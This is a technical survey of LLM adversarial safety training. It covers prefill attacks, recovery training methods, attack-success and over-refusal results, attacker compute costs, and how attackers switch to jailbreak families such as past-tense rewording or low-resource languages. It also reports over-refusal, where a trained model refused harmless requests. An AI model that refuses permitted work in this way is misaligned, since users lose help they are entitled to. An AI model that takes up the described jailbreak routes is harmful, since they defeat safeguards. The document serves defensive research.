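Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one, so training can produce most of the apparent safety by making that opening likely.

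The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product toward zero by lowering only the first factor, leaving the second close to 1. Ordinary safety training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers don't begin to help and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes, and few of those begin harmfully once the language model has learned to open with a refusal.

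An attacker can make a model begin to comply by supplying a prefill, the opening words of an answer that the model then continues. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. Llama 2-chat 7B gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when the prefill was five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it was 40 tokens.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained it to refuse immediately half the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. The prefill success rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests, although the training data contained no adversarial suffixes.

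This protection weakens as the prefilled answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) used prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. After 500 tokens, models with this kind of recovery training refused only about 40% of the time. The commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures may understate safety, because the researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed a model that drifted into harmless text.

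### What a loss on fixed answers leaves open

The methods that combine an away term and a toward term, including R2D2 and DAT, usually train on one refusal and one harmful answer per prompt. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ask what such a loss implies about recovery. They define $r(w)$ as the probability that the finished answer refuses the request, given that the model has already written $w$. It depends on what the model does next:

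$$r(w) = \sum_{v} P_\theta(v\mid x',w)\; r(w\oplus v)$$

Here $x'$ is the attack prompt, $v$ is a possible next token, and $w\oplus v$ is the answer with $v$ added. All possible answers form a tree in which each partial answer branches into its possible next tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer the request for a fake bank email with "Sorry, I can't do that" and to avoid "Sure, here is the email". The table shows a small part of the tree, with invented probabilities and no punctuation.

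| Answer so far | Possible next words | Words whose probability affects the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Sorry" (98%), "Sure" (1%), "Subject" (1%) | "Sorry" and "Sure" |
| "Sorry" | "I", "but" | "I" |
| "Sure" | "here", "but", "this" | "here" |
| "Subject" | The rest of the email, or a refusal | None |

Proposition 1 concerns openings that the loss doesn't cover, such as "Subject", which would start the email itself. Two models have the same training loss if they differ only in what they do after this word, even if the first always refuses and the second always finishes the email. If "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" never does, the first model refuses 99% of the time from an empty answer and the second 98%. An ordinary test barely distinguishes them because the gap can't exceed the 1% chance of starting with "Subject". But if an attacker prefills "Subject", the first model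 always refuses and the second never does.

Proposition 2 covers response openings that the loss affects only by penalizing the harmful answer. After "Sure", the away term penalizes the word "here". A model can remove the penalty by writing "Sure, but I can't help with that", or "Sure, this should work" followed by the email. Both bring the probability of "here" to zero, so the away term can't favor the refusal.

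Both propositions assume that the next-token probabilities after each partial answer can vary independently, as if the model were a table with a separate row for every combination of prompt and partial answer. A real network computes all the rows from the same weights, so training it to refuse after one opening may also change what it does after others. The propositions therefore show that the loss doesn't require recovery, but a trained network may still recover.

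Shared weights may not solve the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that, in safety fine-tuning from a base model, the later positions of an answer contribute only small gradients, so learning concentrates on the tokens that begin the refusal. That argument concerns ordinary safety training, though, and experiments are needed to show how well an adversarially trained model recovers after it begins to comply.

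### Training on the model's own harmful answers

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains the model at the partial answers it actually produces under attack. It uses a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, which receives the plain request. The copy in training, called the student, receives the attack prompt. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Attack the current model on 100 harmful requests with GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, AutoDAN and Inpainting, about 228,000 attempts in all. Keep up to 16 successful prompts per request and attack.
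2. Freeze a copy of the model as the teacher, and drop any request that it fulfills without an attack.
3. Have the student answer the attack prompts, and keep the answers that a judge rates harmful.
4. At every token of these answers, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
5. Update the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

At the end of the round, the student becomes both the next student and the next teacher. For a harmful answer $y$ of $R$ tokens, the loss is essentially

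$$\mathcal{L}_h = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t), \qquad p_t = P_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the plain request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the teacher's weights. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It weights each word by the student's own probability, so it mainly penalizes words that the student is likely to write and the teacher isn't.

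Suppose that after "Sure" the attacked student gives "here" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the divergence falls from 1.15 to 0.03. The teacher provides a target probability for every likely next word, so lowering "here" while raising "this" would not reduce the loss unless the teacher also gave "this" a high probability.

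A second term of equal weight applies the same divergence to the student's answers to ordinary prompts. Both copies receive the same prompt for this term, which keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour. This term is ASD's retain loss, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues call the benign anchor.

Proposition 3 connects the divergence to recovery. If $K(w)$ is the expected sum of the divergences over the rest of the student's answer after $w$, then

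$$\big|\,r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

For example, if the teacher turns back 95% of the time after "Sure" and $K$ is 0.02, the student turns back at least 85% of the time. But $K$ is summed over tokens, so an average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 more tokens gives $K=2$, and the bound then permits any difference. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points over those tokens would require an average of 0.0001. ASD also averages the divergence over tokens, groups all but the teacher's 100 likeliest tokens together, and trains only on harmful answers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a small training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small $K$ everywhere.

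The bound is also useful only if the teacher itself recovers. For Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues added an instruction telling the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions matter in a similar method without attack prompts. The instructions turned between 9% and 78% of the frozen teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. On all three models, students gave fewer harmful answers when the instruction corrected their teacher more often, though the comparison covers only three instructions per model.

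### Recovery in practice

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested recovery with 59 compliant answers that the undefended Qwen2.5-14B had written to 30 harmful requests. They gave each trained model the plain request and up to 16 tokens of the answer, then sampled eight continuations.

Without a prefill, the DAT and ASD versions of Qwen almost always refused. With an eight-token prefill, DAT no longer refused explicitly, while ASD still refused in a substantial share of cases. ASD refused or steered away from the request more often than DAT at every prefill length, although the gap shrank as the prefill grew.

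The DAT model seldom complied, however. It usually stopped after a few tokens or repeated one token in a loop. Such output is useless to an attacker, so the model was mostly safe in that narrow sense, even though it didn't recover. This breakdown is consistent with the propositions, since the loss doesn't determine what the model should write at those points.

The results on Llama-3-8B are less favorable to ASD. After eight tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often than ASD (16% against 6%). After 16 tokens, ASD complied 13% of the time and DAT 11%. DAT again produced mostly broken output, so ASD's answers were more coherent, but no fewer of them were harmful.

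Sixteen tokens is also a short prefill. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that recovery could fade with much longer prefills, and ASD's attacked answers in training had at most 256 tokens. The narrowing lead on Qwen suggests the same.

### One refusal sentence

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that models trained with DAT answered almost every harmful request with the same sentence. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, 1,000 times each, without an attack. The DAT version of Qwen gave the same answer in 99.66% of the 100,000 samples and produced 268 distinct answers. The undefended model gave 99,699 distinct answers and the ASD model 99,981. On Llama, DAT's most common answer made up 99.74% of samples, compared with 4.75% for ASD.

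A model might repeat one sentence because it has become more likely to refuse in general, or because only that sentence has become more likely. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers measured how training changed the probability of a fixed set of texts after plain harmful requests. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token for Qwen, over at most the first 16 tokens of each text.

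| Text | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own most frequent refusals | +4.03 | +1.04 |
| Refusals common in other models | −32.8 | +1.59 |
| Generic refusals | −45.5 | +0.75 |
| Harmful answers | −105.8 | −0.83 |

DAT made each token of its own refusal about 56 times as likely on average, and each token of a generic refusal about $10^{20}$ times less likely. The DAT model had therefore learned one refusal string and become much less likely to refuse with different wording. ASD made all three kinds of refusal more likely.

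The DAT objective of Hu and colleagues has no loss cutoffs, which may explain the size of these changes. The scores come from one training run per model, and those in the first row are based on only one or two sentences per model.

Two rounds of ASD on top of the DAT model did not restore variety. The model's most common answer rose to 99.89% of samples. This is unsurprising because the teacher in these rounds was the DAT model itself, which already gave that answer most often.

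Fixed refusal wording may also add to over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models complied with more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones when their training data used 15 different refusal phrasings instead of one standard sentence. Training only on the explanation, without a refusal sentence, helped more. Varied wording isn't enough by itself, since ASD's Qwen model refused more of XSTest's safe prompts than DAT's did.

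### Attack success and over-refusal

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested all the models on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests, with the same attack code. The attack columns show success rates in percent, and the last column shows compliance with XSTest's safe prompts.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Best-of-all | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
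| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

Most of the gap between DAT and ASD on Qwen comes from PAIR. Without PAIR, DAT's best-of-all rate would be between 11% and 19%, and ASD's would be 11% or 12%. When Hu and colleagues tested the same DAT model, PAIR never succeeded and the best-of-all rate was 18%. The new tests used a stronger version of PAIR, which broke the undefended Qwen on 92% of requests, compared with 45% for the version Hu and colleagues used.

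ASD also had an advantage in these tests because it trained on prompts from every attack in the table, except that only the Llama version trained on the repeated request. DAT trained on diffusion prompts and continuous perturbations. The test requests were new to both models, but the attack families were not new to ASD, so its low rates are weak evidence of how well it resists other attacks. The GCG runs used 250 steps, half the standard number.

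The Llama result is somewhat optimistic for another reason. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained for ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest best-of-all rate on the test requests. The rate was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth.

ASD made Qwen refuse many harmless requests, and compliance on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 84% to 31%. On questions that use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense, such as how to kill a Python process, the refusal rate rose from 8% for the undefended model to 68% for the ASD model. Sometimes the ASD model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway. Its MMLU score fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%.

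On Llama, ASD was about as compliant as DAT and much harder to attack. Half of the 1,000 prompts in ASD's benign term were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which probably helped. On Qwen, the benign term used only ordinary chats.

Over-refusal would have been worse without that term. After a single round of ASD with the term, Llama-3-8B complied with 75.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, but attacks still succeeded on 98% of requests. After a single round without it, attacks succeeded on only 1% of requests, but the model complied with none of the safe prompts.

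The same test included supervised training on the teacher's refusals to the plain requests. With a benign term, one round gave a best-of-all rate of 51% and XSTest compliance of 40.4%. Three rounds gave 2% and 3.6%. In the main Llama run, three rounds of ASD gave 34% and 60.0%, better on both measures than one round of supervised training. That run used a different learning rate, an instructed teacher and the harmless look-alike prompts, so those differences could explain the better result. Akhondzadeh and colleagues do not claim that ASD beats supervised training, and say that a fair comparison would need equally robust models.

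## How quickly do attackers adapt to the prompts a model was trained on?

Attackers can often adapt by running a single new search for a prompt that works, and sometimes without a search, by rewording the request in a way that training did not cover. Most studies measure how often attacks succeed after the attacker adapts, and some measure how much compute adapting takes. Few measure the time it takes in hours or days.

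### Three measures of adaptation

The simplest measure repeats the same search against the trained weights. Let $A(\theta)$ be the set of prompts that a search finds against weights $\theta$, let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the weights before and after training, and let $\text{ASR}(A,\theta)$ be the success rate of prompts $A$ on a model with weights $\theta$. The attacker's gain from adapting is

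$$\text{ASR}\big(A(\theta_1),\theta_1\big) - \text{ASR}\big(A(\theta_0),\theta_1\big)$$

After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model, new attacks succeeded 39% of the time and old prompts 0.3% of the time. Against the 2026 version of R2D2, new GCG searches succeeded on 61.3% of requests, while old suffixes replayed from a separate source model succeeded on 25%.

An attacker can also switch to a prompt family that the trainer left out. Evaluators measure this by the success rate of attacks outside the training set, so the result depends on which attacks they thought to try.

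Success rates don't show how much effort an attack took. Two models can both have an attack success rate of 100%, even if one fails on the first rewording of a prompt and the other fails only after a long search. The third measure is therefore the compute an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate.

### Counting the attacker's compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from computer security, where engineers describe a system's strength by the work needed to break it. It measures that work in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs), where each operation is a basic arithmetic step. A forward pass takes about $2NL$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens.

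The comparison covers three attacks. The template attack puts the request into one of eight fixed templates, such as a role-play, chosen at random at each step. It uses compute for the target's answer and for a judge model that reads it. PAIR also uses compute for an attacker model that rewrites the prompt. GCG uses compute for the answer and the judge, plus 128 candidate suffixes and a gradient at each step.

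Each attack runs for up to $\lambda$ steps per request and stops when the judge finds a harmful answer. Let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average compute spent per request by then. The cost to 50% risk is

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

Suppose each attack step takes 10 TFLOPs per request, and the attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests at the first step and 20 more at the second. After one step, the risk is 30% and the average compute is 10 TFLOPs per request tried. Only the remaining 70 requests need a second step, which raises the risk to 50% and the average to 17 TFLOPs. The attacker has then used 1,700 TFLOPs on 50 successes, or 34 per success.

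Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed each attack at most ten steps. If an attack hadn't broken half of the requests by then, they recorded the effort it required as infinite, although a longer search might have succeeded. Ten GCG steps with 128 candidates each test 1,280 suffixes, about 0.5% as many as a standard search.

### How the cost grows with model size

The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat model on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The last column gives the success rate after ten steps on the smallest and largest models.

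| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase, 0.5B to 7B | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24.3 | 196.6 | 482.0 | 19.8 times | 98% → 67% |
| PAIR | 18.2 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 2.7 times | 99% → 94% |
| Templates | 8.5 | 14.9 | 23.2 | 2.7 times | 100% → 93% |

GCG needed almost 20 times as many resources, while the template attack needed less than three times as many. The increases were similar on 200 HarmBench requests, at 20 and 2.8 times. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is strongly protected against GCG but nearly as exposed as a smaller one to attacks that need few resources.

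Much of the increase in GCG's compute comes from the size of the model. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so testing one suffix on it takes about 15 times as much compute. The lower success rate shows that the 7B model also took more steps to break, but that accounts for the smaller part of the increase.

The template attack's increase is small partly because the researchers count a call to an 8-billion-parameter judge in every attempt, and that call takes the same compute whatever the size of the target. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need the judge. Without it, each template attempt would also take about 15 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the smallest one.

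The absolute figures are also uncertain. By the paper's formula, a single judge call on 1,800 tokens, the low end of the reported range, takes about 29 TFLOPs, yet the reported total for the whole template attack on the smallest model is only 8.5 TFLOPs.

Templates still take far less compute than GCG when the judge is excluded. A 250-token answer from a 7B model takes about 3.5 TFLOPs, while one GCG step on a 100-token prompt takes about 183, roughly 50 times as much. But the comparison between 19.8 and 2.7 exaggerates how differently the two attacks respond to model size.

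### Training against the expensive family only

An attacker who can choose among several families will pick the cheapest one that works. If $F$ is the set of families available and $C_f(\theta)$ is the cost of reaching the desired success rate with family $f$, the attacker pays

$$C(\theta) = \min_{f\in F} C_f(\theta)$$

On the 7B model, the template attack needs the least compute, at 23.2 TFLOPs. If training on suffixes made GCG require 100 times as much compute, the minimum would still be 23.2. If training on templates then made them useless, the minimum would rise only to PAIR's 48.3. Training therefore gains little until it covers the attack families that need little compute, and suffix training usually takes up the largest share of training compute. For example, in the *MIXAT* tests, the released R2D2 model almost always resisted GCG but often failed against human-written jailbreaks.

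Suffix training still has some value because attackers can copy a suffix that works, so one may run the search and many others may use the result. Models may also refuse some requests under attacks that need little compute and comply only after a suffix search, which would explain why adding GCG prompts lowered MixAT's best-of-all rates.

Attackers can also search for suffixes on a model that takes less compute to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on one model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further search steps barely raised the success rate. They identify the source model as the 0.5B Qwen2.5 in their results but as an 8B model in their description of the setup. Using an 8B source model would save the attacker almost no compute.

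Training against only low-compute, natural-language attacks may make a model more vulnerable to other attacks, such as GCG. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. On HarmBench, this training lowered PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75% and the template attack's from 86% to 83%. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67% on HarmBench and from 28% to 63% on JailbreakBench.

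Ehghaghi and colleagues explain the model's increased vulnerability to GCG by the mismatch between natural-language training prompts and optimized token strings. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why the model became easier to break. The result covers one pair of models and very short searches, so it doesn't show that natural-language training generally weakens resistance to suffixes. It does show that trainers should check whether robustness to attack families left out of training has fallen, as well as whether it has failed to improve.

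A model can also be easier to attack on some kinds of harmful request than its average cost indicates. For the SafeRL model under the template attack, the cost to reach 50% risk was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime.

Waiting may even help an attacker, because further training can make a model easier to attack. Tulu 3 is an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On HarmBench, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk after supervised fine-tuning, 40.9 after DPO, and 25.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. GCG couldn't reach 50% within ten steps after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after each of the later stages. None of these stages was adversarial training, but a hardened model could also become easier to attack if its developer continues to fine-tune it for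 other purposes.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues studied how attack and defence compute trade off in the classifiers described earlier. In each training round, they ran GCG on the current model to make 200 new attacked examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They saved the model after each round and attacked it with varying amounts of compute.

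More attack compute steadily raised the success rate, both before and after adversarial training. The researchers found no point at which further search stopped paying off. They then calculated how much attack compute was needed to reach a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points for each model size lie close to a straight line, so

$$A \approx k\,D^{s}$$

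where $A$ is the attack compute, $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $s$ is the slope of the line, and $k$ depends on the model. If $s$ is 1, an attacker must double $A$ whenever the defender doubles $D$. For every model size in the main test, on a spam filter, $s$ was below 1. With an invented slope of 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much makes the attacker spend only twice as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker's success rate rises.

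The slope was even lower when the attacker used a new method or put the tokens in a different position. This result matters most for adaptation because defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face.

Defenders may benefit from larger models. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, although each round took more compute and the total was higher. As models grew, the attacker also needed more compute for a given amount of defence. If this trend continued to much larger models, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending, but the attacker had the advantage at every size in the study.

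Increasing model size without adversarial training improved robustness less reliably. On movie-review classification, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam classification, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

The comparison of slopes also leaves out that the defender spends compute once, while the attacker spends it on every input. In the spam test, adversarial training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute and cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute per input, so the whole defence took about as much compute as attacking ten inputs. This will matter to an attacker who needs thousands of harmful answers, though it may not matter to one who needs only one.

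The results may not carry over to chat models, whose responses have no single correct label. The defender also trained only on GCG attacks, and Howe and colleagues note that a method that uses less compute could change the slopes in the defender's favour.

In tests of whether protection carries over between attacks, training on GCG protected well against the weaker BEAST attack at every model size. Training on random suffixes gave much less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Training on a weak attack to save compute may therefore give little protection when attackers switch to a stronger one.

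### Two measurements of the same model

An attacker can also succeed more often by running a known attack better. Two research teams ran PAIR against the same released model, the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. PAIR succeeded on none of the requests for Hu and colleagues and on 35% for Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who used their own code. The table gives PAIR's success rate in percent on every model both teams tested.

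| Model | Hu and colleagues | Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 45 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 0 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 30 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 15 | 56 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 9 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 38 |

(Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts.)

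A gap between 0 and 35 successes in 100 requests is too large to be due to chance. PAIR's results vary from run to run, as the *MIXAT* experiments showed, but here the rates moved in the same direction on all six models.

The budgets look the same. Both teams gave PAIR 20 rounds per request, and both counted a request as broken if any attempt worked.

The judge is also an unlikely cause. Both teams used StrongREJECT with a threshold of 0.5. If the second team's judge had counted more responses as successful, success rates should have risen most for attacks with many attempts, such as Inpainting. But Inpainting's success rate on the Qwen DAT model was 14% in the first test and 11% in the second. GCG, Best-of-N and the repeated request also gave nearly the same results on that model in both tests.

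The remaining explanation is a difference in how PAIR was implemented. The attack depends on the model that writes the prompts, the instructions it receives, and how much of its earlier attempts it sees. Hu and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B as the attacker. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report only that their implementation was much more successful, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

The weaker version of PAIR ranked the four Llama models in the same order as the stronger one, but it understated the vulnerability of the three defended models more than that of the undefended one. The stronger version was a little over twice as successful on the undefended Llama and about four to five times as successful on the defended ones. One would expect this when a search is barely strong enough, because the requests that still succeed after training take the most searching. A weak attack therefore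 makes a defence look better both in absolute terms and relative to no defence.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the two sets of results are very close for every attack except PAIR, but this is truer of Qwen than of Llama. On the Llama DAT model, Inpainting succeeded on 32% of requests in the first test and 15% in the second. On the undefended Llama, GCG succeeded on 39% in the first and 59% in the second. Differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between papers may therefore come from differences in testing as much as from differences in training.

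### Switching to another family

Attackers can gain more by switching to another family of attacks than by improving a familiar attack. Switching to Inpainting had this effect against MixAT, and Hu and colleagues found the same with two other defences of Llama-3-8B. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests against latent adversarial training and 3% against circuit breakers, while Inpainting succeeded on 94% and 92%. Best-of-N, which makes random spelling changes, succeeded on 56% against circuit breakers.

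Attackers can switch to some new kinds of prompt without running a search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a harmful request as a question about the past was often enough to get an answer from safety-trained models, including R2D2. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, had similar success by translating requests into languages that are rare in training data. An attacker can apply either method to a newly trained model within minutes, using an ordinary chatbot or translation tool.

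### How fast the defender can respond

A defender can catch up quickly with an attack once someone has noticed it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included harmful requests written in the past tense and found that it could learn to refuse them.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defenses built from as few as one example of each jailbreak strategy. They had a language model write many similar prompts, and their best method used these to fine-tune a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chat model. With one example per strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15 on a set that differed from the examples.

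This approach is fast partly because the chat model's weights don't change, so the developer doesn't have to recheck its general abilities after every update. The drop from 240 to 15 shows that protection still weakens as attackers move away from the observed examples, and defenders have no examples to copy when a strategy hasn't been reported. A guard that trains against an evolving attacker, like the one in *DARWIN*, could protect against some of these attacks.

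Changing the chat model itself takes more data and more rounds. Howe and colleagues used 1,000 attacked examples over five rounds to cut GCG's success rate on several classification tasks from above 90% to below 20%. They dealt with one attack on simple tasks, whereas ASD faced several attack families at once.

The first ASD round on Qwen2.5-14B cut GCG's success rate to 7% and AutoDAN's to 1%, but PAIR's only to 33% and Inpainting's only to 86%. For 90% of requests, at least one attack still succeeded, and two more rounds lowered that share to 22%.

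The successful prompts in the training pool shifted in the same way. GCG supplied the most at the start, and Inpainting supplied most of them after one round. Later pools again contained many GCG and Best-of-N prompts. In effect, the attacker switched to whichever family still worked, so a single round of retraining could not show how robust the model would be against the next round of attacks.
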